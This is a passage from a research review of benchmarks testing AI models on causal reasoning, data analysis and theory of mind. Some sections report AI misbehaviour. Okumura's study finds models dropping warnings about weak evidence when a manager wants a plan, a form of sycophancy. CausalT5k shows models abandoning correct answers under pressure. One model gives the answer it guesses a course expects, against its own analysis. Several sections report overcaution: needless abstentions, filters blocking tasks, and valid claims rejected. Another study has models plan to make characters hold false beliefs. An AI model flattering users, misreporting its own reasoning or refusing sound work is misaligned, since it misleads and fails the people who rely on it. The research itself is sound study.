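If the models had only learned CLadder's patterns, they should do badly on a similar test from another source. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has 1,200 counterfactual questions that use invented words for variables, so background knowledge would not help. A typical question gives a chain of five to nine events, in which one causes the next or two together cause a third, and asks whether the last would occur if the first had not. Half the answers are yes and half are no.

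Clarke and colleagues report that every commercial model they tried scored near chance, including GPT-5-nano, which is not in the table and got 51.2%. The random forest they had trained on CLadder got 79.1%.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher CounterBench score for GPT-5.5: 83.57%, compared with the 50% to 52% or so that Clarke and colleagues had measured. Five other leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored between 77% and 86%.

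The prompt may account for some of the difference. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, whereas Chen and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o's score rose from 52.8% to 75.8% when it was prompted to extract the causal graph and work through the problem in stages. It's less clear why GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% with reasoning switched on, since it can take those steps before answering. A model that answers "no" to everything also gets exactly 50% on this test, and some of the older models that Chen and colleagues tested gave the same answer throughout whole categories. A quirk of prompting or scoring seems more likely than an inability to follow a short chain of events, especially in a model that gets 94% on CLadder's counterfactuals. Testing this would require running both prompts on the same model.

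Even the higher scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning. The forest's score of 79.1% means that CounterBench has surface patterns too, and four of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested either scored below the forest or beat it by less than one point.

### Questions without a single right answer

Decisions outside a test rarely come with a complete causal graph. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench to get closer to ordinary "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Its 220 questions cover science, history and society, and are rewritten from sources such as Quora, the forum AlternateHistory and the *xkcd What If* site. Models answer in free text.

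There is no single correct answer, so a language model, GPT-5.4, scores the responses. It first breaks each response into claims and the links between them, then rates it on two metrics.

- The process metric is the share of causal links that the answer's own text clearly supports. Suppose an answer states that without smartphones people would have shared fewer photographs, and that social media would therefore have grown more slowly. The judge decides whether the text really states that link, in that direction. If it accepts 13 links out of 20, the score is 65%.
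- The rubric metric uses a list of requirements for each question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The judge gives each requirement 1 to 10 points, and the metric is the average as a percentage of 10.

The final score is the mean of the two. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11%. The other four models scored between 52% and 56%.

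The process metric checks whether an answer states a causal link, not whether the link is true, so a score of 64.62% does not mean being right about two-thirds of the time. A clear but false explanation can score well, and an expert who leaves out an obvious step loses points. The judge is also instructed to reject a link by default.

The scoring seems fairly consistent. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the ranking stayed the same and the final scores moved by an average of 0.63 points. The judge's final scores also had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores, compared with 0.94 between different people's scores. But people only checked the scoring and did not take the test, so nobody knows whether a good historian would get 60% or 95%. WhatIfBench can therefore rank models, but it doesn't support the claim that they reason about causes worse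 than people do.

### Where the errors arise

Wang and colleagues also classified the faults in answers that scored below 60%. The most common fault for every model was a causal gap, where the answer states a consequence without supporting the steps that lead to it. Another was premise drift, where the answer departs from the imagined change, for instance by reverting to real-world facts. Premise drift affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 30% and 39% of the other models'.

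METER, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because it has a human baseline and tests all three causal levels on the same passage. It contains 4,145 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. In one example, a patient's coronary artery stays blocked for four hours, and the damage to the heart grows with time. The questions are what caused the poor blood supply, what a procedure to reopen the artery would do, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

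| | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Predicting the result of an action | 84.7% | 92.8% |
| Counterfactual | 77.5% | 91.0% |

The gap grows from about two points to more than thirteen. This is decent evidence about performance, but only for the models of late 2025, since the newest that Li and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models. The human figures come from five undergraduates who answered questions on a sample of 100 passages. The selection of passages also worked against the models. Li and colleagues kept only those causes and effects that three language models, including GPT-5, had judged unrelated without seeing the passage. This was meant to exclude remembered facts, but it also removed cases where a model's background knowledge would help. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) point out in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*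 that the passages come largely from Wikipedia and news articles, which are a poor substitute for clinical records or legal case files.

Each wrong option in METER represents a particular kind of mistake, so the errors show how a model went wrong. When Gemini 3 Flash failed to find a cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant detail from the passage. On counterfactuals, 50.5% of its errors were unfounded statements, which the passage neither contains nor implies. In the heart example, a claim that the procedure halves mortality would be unfounded, because the record gives no such figure. Another 26.3% contradicted the passage or the premise of the question. Inventing support was therefore more common than ignoring the changed premise, and it may also be worse in a prescribing system, because a doctor checking forty renewals in an afternoon could easily miss an invented detail that sounds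 medically plausible.

Some errors seem to occur because the model fails to use an ability it has. Chang and Geng gave GPT-5.2 a different set of 1,360 causal scenarios, and it answered 96.3% correctly. They then gave it feedback on the 50 or so it had got wrong. It corrected 24.5% of these when told only about the outcome, and 77.6% when the feedback criticised its causal reasoning, for example by pointing to a confounder it had not considered. The criticism in the main experiment came partly from the benchmark's own material, which may have made correction easier. Still, a model that can fix most of its mistakes after a pointed objection has more of a reliability problem than a knowledge problem, and this matters for delegated decisions because nobody would be there to object.

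### Changing a premise and changing it back

In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a check called double counterfactual consistency, which needs neither a critic nor an answer key. A model answers a question, changes one of the question's premises and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match.

In one of their examples, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, making 62 toys in all. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 correctly calculated that there were 14 balls. It then supposed that the total was 70 and correctly got 22. To restore the original question, it only had to change the total back to 62, but it also changed the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6 and got 16 balls. Its arithmetic was right each time, but it failed to keep track of which fact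 had changed.

This study tested small open models such as Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, so its failure rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. Its method is more useful. Discarding inconsistent attempts and letting the model try again improved accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added condition, but results on altered programming problems were mixed.

A hospital could use the same idea without knowing the right answer in advance. It could ask a system about a patient with healthy kidneys, then ask it to suppose the kidneys are failing, then to suppose they are healthy again, and check whether the original advice returns. Running the steps separately would be safer, because a model that can see its first answer may just repeat it. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B did this after they deliberately overtrained it to give matching answers. Like asking the same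 question twice, the check misses mistakes the system makes every time, such as overlooking potassium supplements.

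## How do models handle data analysis and requests for causal advice?

CLadder questions supply a causal graph and probabilities, but a hospital that wants to know whether a drug works has to start from its records. Whoever analyses them must work out what influences what and decide whether the drug's effect is identifiable. They can then estimate the effect or abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient.

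### Questions the data cannot answer

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests these steps together. A program generates a new structural causal model and draws a table of data from it. Language models then give the variables realistic names, write a story about what causes what, and check the story against the causal graph. The agent being tested gets the story and the table, but not the equations that generated the data. In many tasks, the program also replaces an important variable with several noisy measurements and reveals the true values for only a small share of the rows. The agent can write and run code but has no internet access.

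Because the researchers know the process that generated the data, they can grade every answer exactly, without a human or AI judge. Abstaining is the only correct response when an effect isn't identifiable, and it counts as a failure otherwise.

One story is about irrigation and soil erosion. Farmers receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate, but they irrigate only if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Irrigation increases erosion and permeable soil reduces it. Nobody has measured permeability, so it is an unrecorded confounder. The task asks which recorded variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. The agent may also answer that no adjustment works but another method can identify the effect, or that the effect isn't identifiable at all.

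The data can't show what irrigation would do on impermeable soil, because farms there never irrigate. A tempting but wrong answer is to use the subsidy as an instrument, a factor that changes the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. Comparing farms with large and small subsidies avoids the confounding, but it measures the effect only on farms whose decision to irrigate depends on the subsidy.

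Suppose half the farms have permeable soil, and irrigation adds 2 tons of erosion per hectare on them. The average effect is 1 ton if irrigation would add nothing on the other half, and 6 tons if it would add 10. The data would be the same in both cases, so the correct answer is that the average effect isn't identifiable.

Seven of the twelve models gave the tempting answer in all three of their attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 justified it by assuming that the effects were linear, which isn't stated in the story. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument reveals only a local effect, but then guessed that the question came from a course where the simpler answer was expected, and wrote that "the problem might not be that nuanced". Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake at first but corrected it as it reasoned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered correctly every time.

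### Scores on two exams

The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based on real datasets and existing collections of questions. The hard exam has 200 tasks, with more questions about identifying and estimating effects, and its measurements are much noisier. Each model took both exams three times. The table gives results for seven of the twelve models, with the realistic exam first in each cell. Binary tasks have a simple right or wrong answer and include every task where the agent should abstain.

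| Model | Binary tasks passed | Passed in all three runs | Median numerical error | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% / 90.4% | 94.1% / 86.6% | 0.084 / 0.155 | 1 / 4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% / 73.0% | 64.7% / 68.0% | 0.080 / 0.121 | 2 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% / 83.9% | 64.7% / 81.4% | 0.149 / 0.140 | 4 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% / 85.4% | 61.8% / 81.4% | 0.103 / 0.125 | 5 / 2 |
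| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% / 65.2% | 76.5% / 61.9% | 0.186 / 0.275 | 8 / 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% / 69.0% | 70.6% / 63.9% | 0.223 / 0.437 | 11 / 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% / 47.4% | 41.2% / 32.0% | 0.267 / 1.022 | 12 / 12 |

For a single effect, the numerical error is the distance between the estimate and the true value, divided by one plus the size of the true value. An estimate of 1.2 for a true effect of 1 has an error of 0.1.

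Scores on the realistic exam's binary tasks vary mostly because some models are better than others at abstaining when a task has no answer. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on every binary task that had an answer, but abstained on only 60% of those that had none. GPT-6 Astra got about 96% of both kinds right. Several models could do the analysis but often gave an answer when the analysis couldn't support one.

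Only 34 tasks on the realistic exam were binary, so the size of Astra's lead is uncertain. The 95% intervals run from 84% to 99% for Astra and from 65% to 91% for GPT-5.5. Astra's first place overall is more certain. When Leban and colleagues repeatedly resampled the exam's tasks, Astra beat each of the other models in at least 96% of the samples.

On the hard exam, Astra again passed the most binary tasks but fell to fourth overall, because the overall score also covers numerical answers and some of the ranges Astra gave for its estimates missed the true value badly. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from fifth to second partly because its provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks on the realistic exam, and the researchers removed scenes that triggered such refusals before they drew up the hard exam.

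Some mistakes come from too much caution. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and an unrecorded factor influences both who gets the drug and who has a stroke, but not blood pressure itself. An analyst can still identify the drug's effect on strokes by estimating its effect on blood pressure, then the effect of blood pressure on strokes among patients with the same treatment, and combining the two. On binary tasks with this structure in the hard exam, the twelve models averaged 40.8%, largely because they saw a hidden confounder and gave up. Astra scored 86.7% and Fable 83.3%.

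### Ranges that are too narrow

Every model was weakest at judging how uncertain its estimates were. Across both exams, the models' 95% intervals for causal effects contained the true value 39% of the time, when they should have contained it 95% of the time. The rate was 79% with clean measurements and 29% with the noisiest.

In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. The median interval of this kind needed to be 2.7 times as wide. An error of that size could easily change a decision. Suppose an agent reports that a drug prevents between 1 and 3 deaths per hundred patients. A range 2.7 times as wide would run from about −0.7 to 4.7, and the hospital would have to consider that the drug might cause deaths.

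Some answers also varied from run to run. In one task the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated it at 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on the same data. The confounder almost completely determined who got the treatment, so there were few comparable untreated cases, and the result depended on which formula the model chose. Many other errors recurred in every run. When a model got a numerical answer badly wrong at least once, it did so in all three runs 52% of the time. For reasoning errors, such as wrongly deciding whether to abstain, the figure was 36%.

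### What memorised patterns can and cannot explain

Memorised answers can't explain the CausalDS scores, because the graphs, stories and data are new. Familiar causal facts don't seem to explain the scores either, because performance stayed stable when the story and variable names changed but the underlying problem stayed the same. The wording of a question also seems unlikely to reveal the size of an effect that the agent has to estimate from a table.

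This is strong evidence that the best models do more than recite causal statements, but the evidence is weaker for some of the others. Kimi K2.6 had the right analysis but chose an answer it associated with textbooks, guessing that a course would expect it. That is close to what critics mean by a causal parrot.

Models could still get some abstentions right by following a general rule. In CausalDS, the average effect is never identifiable in a basic graph with an instrument, so a model could learn to abstain whenever it recognises one. It would still have to find the instrument in an unfamiliar story, as a human analyst would. Training a simple program on CausalDS tasks, as Clarke and colleagues did with CLadder, would show whether surface features of the stories are enough to answer correctly.

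The stories also describe every causal link and name the factor that nobody measured. Working these out is a large part of an analyst's job. The models reconstructed the graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. Hospital records don't come with such a story, so an analyst may have to think of the missing confounder unaided.

### Designing a study of a real policy

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives models less help, with no causal graph and no data. It uses 744 published studies of real policies. For each study, a model reads about the policy, its setting and the aim of the research. The model must then propose a way to measure the policy's effect, including the method, variables and groups to compare, and explain its reasoning.

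One of the studies tested whether government support keeps rural grocery shops open. Shops that receive support may differ from other shops in many ways, so the study used regression discontinuity. This method compares cases just above and just below a cutoff for receiving support, because these should be nearly alike.

The benchmark scores each proposal from 0 to 1 on how closely it matches the published design. The main results use 74 papers from 2025, to reduce the chance that they were in the models' training data. Overall scores ranged from 0.415 to 0.578, with GPT-5.1 the highest. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on choosing the method, with 0.541, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.493.

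Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't. A program that always named this method would be right 57% of the time, more often than any of the models working alone was when choosing a method. Dividing the work among several agents, including one that criticised the design, raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665. With the same arrangement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.650 on choosing the method.

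Shi and colleagues conclude that the models are good at extracting relevant details but often fail to combine them into a coherent design. That may be true, but their score measures agreement with one published study, and there is often more than one defensible way to study a policy. It is also hard to know whether 0.578 is poor without scores from economists on the same task. The models tested date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

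### When a manager asks for advice

Both these benchmarks make it clear that the task is causal analysis, whereas a manager is more likely to ask for help presenting a plan to the board. Hiroshi Okumura's *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (June 2026) tested whether models still point out weak causal evidence when the request is practical.

Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. In one, a firm adopted AI and improved its workflow at the same time, and the time staff spent writing reports then fell by 40%. None of the scenarios contains enough evidence to say that AI caused the improvement.

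Each scenario had two versions with the same facts. The academic version asked the model to examine the data logically from the perspective of causal relationships, and the practical version asked for management advice. Four models answered each version ten times, giving 480 answers. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the possibility that the supposed effect was the cause. A vague warning to think carefully did not count.

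| Model | Cautious, academic request | Cautious, practical request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% |

Nearly all the cautious practical answers came from one scenario, in which the manager asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the manager had already chosen a direction and wanted help with it, for example in explaining it effectively. Only one of the 200 answers in those five scenarios was cautious.

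In a second experiment, Okumura followed each practical answer with the prompt "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." This restored caution in 71.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers that had lacked it and 100% of GPT-5.5's, with the two Claude models in between. The prompt didn't mention confounders or any other specific flaw, so the models had to find the problems themselves. They evidently had the ability but did not use it reliably without being prompted.

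Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful makes them leave out doubts when a user wants a plan. This would be a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or approve of the user despite contrary evidence. The explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it examined only the models' answers.

The experiment also doesn't show that the models would notice the problem with a less specific hint. The academic request and the follow-up both included instructions to consider causal relationships, so the models may just have been following them. A neutral follow-up, such as a request to check the answer again, would better test whether they can find the flaw without that hint.

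Using a model as judge is a smaller concern. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own. Okumura scored 50 of its practical answers without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with 90% of them. The check was limited, and Okumura also wrote the scoring rules, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points in all four models.

The narrow range of scenarios matters more, because all six are about companies adopting AI and the size of the effect could be quite different in medicine or finance. All the prompts were also in Japanese, and ten answers to the same prompt are not ten independent cases. The study tested only models, and a human consultant hired to help sell a plan might leave out the same warnings.

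Even so, the result matters for delegation because agents mostly receive practical requests. An agent told to prepare a company's AI rollout may never be asked whether the evidence supports one. Developers could add an automatic check for this before any action takes effect, and Okumura suggests assigning the check to an agent that did not write the proposal.

### Caution about sound evidence

An automatic check could also make a system doubt good evidence. The evidence in all of Okumura's scenarios was weak, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by also including valid causal claims, such as those supported by randomised trials. In a balanced set of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. GPT-5.2 rejected all the invalid claims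 and accepted 90% of the valid ones.

Asking a model to think again can also make its answers worse. In another 304 cases, Geng and colleagues pressured models after their first answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 75.2%, which cut Sonnet's accuracy from 96.7% to 27.3%. Okumura's follow-up was gentler, but it needs testing on well-supported claims before anyone builds it into an agent.

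A useful abstention also explains what is missing. In one *CausalT5k* case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they are also more experienced and train harder. A good answer points out these differences and declines to endorse the claim that the ball improves scores without a fair comparison, such as assigning brands at random to players of similar skill. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) also gives credit for conditional answers, which state what would follow under each plausible version of the missing facts. A doctor or manager who has to act today may find a conditional answer more useful than a refusal.

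Models that identify a flaw in a claim don't always act on it. Geng and colleagues gave 1,000 flawed claims to five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models identified the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they identified it and still failed to reject the claim. The warning may still help when a person makes the final decision. But if a prescribing system acts alone and withholds the drug, the patient doesn't benefit from its note that severity might explain the death rate.

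## Can models work out what people think and feel?

A correct prescription can still do harm if the patient misunderstands it. If a patient takes two 10 mg tablets a day and the pharmacy switches to 20 mg tablets without saying so, the patient should now take one but will go on taking two. To foresee this, a doctor has to keep track of what the patient believes as well as what is true. Psychologists call this theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel, and to predict their behaviour from it.

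The best-known test is the false-belief task. Adu puts a flower in a chest and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Where will Adu look for it when he gets back? He will look in the chest, because he doesn't know that Lin moved it. Someone who answers "the suitcase" has given the flower's real location and ignored what Adu believes.

The test works only if Adu's belief is false. If Lin had left the flower alone, anyone could answer correctly from the flower's position without thinking about Adu. Children start to pass at about age four. Harder versions involve beliefs about beliefs, such as where Lin expects Adu to look.

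### The early dispute

Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat adults on several theory of mind tests.

Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that such successes could be fragile. GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks but failed after small changes, such as making the container transparent so that the character could see inside. This suggested that the model had learned the usual answer to a familiar kind of story, since the standard tasks were probably in its training data. But the review also mentions research that traced many of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of how the world works. Even a model that is good at tracking beliefs will misjudge what a character believes if it has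 not learned that people can see through clear plastic.

### What reasoning changed

Models that reason before answering do much better, as de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which together gave only one wrong answer on the standard false-belief stories. They also wrote new stories with changes like Ullman's, because newer models might have trained on the originals, and reported scores for seven of the new stories.

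On five of those seven stories, Claude scored 100% with reasoning switched on and 70% with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes the label himself, and then reads it. The label says "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude said Jake would believe the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps models find answers they could already reach, which would make the earlier failures a problem of reliability.

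No model got full marks on the other two stories. In one, Adu puts the flower *on* the chest and Lin moves it onto the suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it as soon as he walks in. Every model still answered that he would look on the chest, and Claude labelled the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning.

De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the room. It is at least as likely that the models gave the standard answer because the story looked so much like the standard one. They did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, but that story says you can see what is inside. This is a very small test, and no people took it. Some readers might also choose the chest, since the story doesn't say whether Adu looks around before he starts searching.

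Older results in the same paper also suggest that some models tend to treat people's beliefs as false even when they are true. On a benchmark with both true and false beliefs, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, got 38.5% and 80.5% respectively. A prescribing system with o1-preview's tendency might assume that a patient who had already halved the dose hadn't heard about the stronger tablets, and tell them to halve it again.

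### The curse of knowledge

Knowing a fact makes it harder to judge what someone who doesn't know it will think. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, and Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested models for it in a paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). In the test, Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four containers. The test-taker estimates the chance that Alice will look in each container first.

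In Birch and Bloom's original 2007 experiment, adults who knew where the violin was rated that container 11 percentage points higher than adults who didn't. GPT-5 showed no such bias. It gave the blue container about 100% whether or not it knew where the violin was.

That answer is right about what Alice believes but may be too confident about what she will do. With the containers rearranged, a real person might go to the spot where the blue one used to be. GPT-5 also overestimated people's accuracy when predicting their answers. It expected them to give the blue container a probability of 80% to 85%, but people in the 2007 study gave it 59% to 71%. If this error is widespread, a system that has to anticipate patients' or jurors' mistakes will expect too few.

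Some models have a related problem when they speak for someone who knows less than they do. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters who could not hear or understand a conversation. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror in a warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish then tells a companion what they said. Each scene had a second version with a different secret, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses.

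Eleven fairly small models with publicly downloadable weights revealed the secret 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain when the character didn't know the language, and 72 points more often when the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked them directly, most of these models could correctly state what the character had heard or understood.

Most of the leading commercial models avoided the mistake. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made it at most 1 point more often than guessing would, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 points more often. The gap reached 26 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at low reasoning effort, but only 3 at high effort.

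Even good results could depend on the format of the instructions. In another set of scenes, changing the layout and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The leak stopped when a model was given only the information its character had. So an agent that writes to a patient's employer shouldn't be given the diagnosis.

### Tests of emotional intelligence

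Tests of emotional intelligence involve reading about a situation and judging what someone probably feels or what they should do. In an example from the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. The options are to argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, silently resent the colleague or steal an idea back. The correct answer on the test is to talk to his superior.

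*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, on five tests of this kind. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people, and all six scored more than one standard deviation above the human average. The human scores came from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly with university students. The models date from around the end of 2024, so the result is a low estimate of what current models can do.

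The meaning of the scores depends on how the right answers were chosen. In one of the five tests, experts chose the most effective action. In the other four, the answers come from psychological theory. For example, test-takers are asked what Alfonso will feel when an unpleasant supervisor leaves. The right answer is relief because, in the theory behind the test, emotions depend on how a person evaluates an event, and the end of something unpleasant should bring relief. In another test, answers earn credit for coping strategies that psychologists consider healthy, such as accepting a setback, but not for dwelling on it or blaming someone.

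A high score on such tests is good evidence that a model knows what psychologists would say about a situation. It is weaker evidence that the advice would work, because nobody checked what happened when real people followed it. Some other tests count the majority's answer as correct, which makes their scores even harder to interpret. Such tests penalise anyone who notices something most people miss, and they may favour language models, which learn from a vast record of what people commonly say.

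The low human average also raises doubts about the answer keys. People lost 44% of the marks, partly because they misjudge emotions but perhaps also because some questions have more than one reasonable answer. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. You could listen to him and risk being late, or cancel the meeting and take him for coffee. The better choice surely depends on the colleague and the meeting.

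The descriptions also spell out some of the cues that the test-taker would otherwise have to notice. In one, Rachel is at a concert. Her heart beats faster, she closes her eyes and she wishes the moment could last forever. A doctor gets no such description of a patient who is too embarrassed to mention the price of a drug, and has to notice the hesitation.

The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, since the full questions for three of the tests are available online. But memorisation is a less likely explanation for their 86% average on a test of regulating one's own emotions, because its questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which it could not have done as well as it did if it had only memorised the answers. When 467 people took both versions, the new ones were about as difficult as the originals, and other participants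 judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original.

### A weakness in communication

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and people on the same 137 questions. Each question describes a social situation, usually in a Chinese setting, and offers three possible responses to rank from best to worst. An answer counts as correct only if the whole order matches the one experts chose, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75.1%, and 14 adults averaged 70.4%.

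The models scored well above people in some areas, such as social responsibility (90.0% against 72.6%). People had a statistically detectable lead in only one of the eleven areas, communication, where they scored 51.8% and the models scored 42.8%. One communication question, about meeting someone for the first time, included the option of "bowing at 180 degrees". About 71% of people ranked this option worst, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second every time. GPT-5.5 explained that it was a sign of politeness.

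This is an odd mistake, but there is little evidence of a general weakness. Only 12 questions covered communication, so a nine-point gap is about one question. Qi and colleagues also treated three runs of each model as separate results, which makes the gap look more certain than it is.

The models also had different weaknesses. On the questions about sustaining a conversation over several turns, Claude Opus 4.7 got everything right, while Qwen3.6-plus got everything wrong. A clinic choosing a system to talk to patients would learn more from testing the model it is considering than from the average across models.

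### The same choice in two settings

A model can also do well on one kind of story without understanding how people behave in general. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for this at Yale. They argue that a real theory of mind is a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, so its answers should stay consistent when only the details of a situation change.

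In one setting, Jason is standing beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. If Jason likes oranges, dislikes apples, and believes that the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges, he should walk to the basket.

The other setting is a film festival, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. A visitor likes romance and dislikes action, and believes the earlier film is an action film and the later one a romance, so the visitor should wait. The choice has the same structure as the one in the first setting, with waiting in place of walking and genres in place of fruit.

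Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents in each of two settings. In both, its predictions fitted a set of human-like rules better than simpler rules, such as always choosing the nearer option. But its predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When it had to infer beliefs and desires from an action, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and only 0.18 for desires. Some of the beliefs and desires it inferred would not have led to that action, according to its own predictions.

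This is a clever method because it checks whether a model's answers are consistent without requiring the model to think like a person. But the study gives no such correlation for people, so it is hard to know how bad 0.48 is. Waiting another 85 minutes is a bigger burden for most people than walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might not answer identically either. The correlation also compares how confident GPT-4o was in each answer, so it could be low even if the model's preferred answers mostly agreed.

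The researchers ran these tests on only one model, in November 2024. They expected other models to perform similarly, but there is no known repeat on a newer model, so we can infer little from the result about GPT-6 or the current Claude models. A repeat would need only a few hundred short questions for each setting, and would be especially useful if run with reasoning switched on and off.

### Planning what someone will believe

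An agent that deals with people also has to foresee how its actions will change their beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models goals for what characters should believe. The models could move people and objects between rooms, but could not persuade anyone by talking.

One goal was for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and a laptop in reception, while she believed the laptop was in the break room. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and only then move the laptop to reception. Moving the laptop first fails because Olivia sees it go.

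Forty people attempted the same 600 tasks, 15 each, on a screen where they could drag the characters around. These are approximate success rates, calculated from the paper's statistics.

| | Goals with a false belief | Goals with only true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 88% |
| People | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 69% |
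| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 86% |

On goals that involved creating a false belief, GPT-5 did much better than people, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and people could be due to chance. On the other goals, GPT-5 did about as well as people and Sonnet scored 25 points lower. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, matched people at creating true beliefs but created a false one in only 1 of 440 tasks. To create a false belief, the agent has to control what the character misses, while a true belief only requires that the character sees what is there.

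The human scores are a rough baseline. Participants were paid online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and they had one attempt at each task in an unfamiliar interface. People did unexpectedly badly in a pilot with a text-only version, which was closer to what the models received. Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's across five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding. Each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks, so chance could account for much of that difference.

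The clearest result is that models can answer questions about people's beliefs well but do much worse when they have to act. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already been reached, and asked the models what everyone believed. On the false-belief tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly for 84% of the stories but reached the goal only 34% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% on the questions and 48% on the actions, while GPT-5 scored 77% and 80%. Someone who chose an agent by its score on the questions would have picked Gemini over GPT-5, even though GPT-5 reached the goal more than twice as often.

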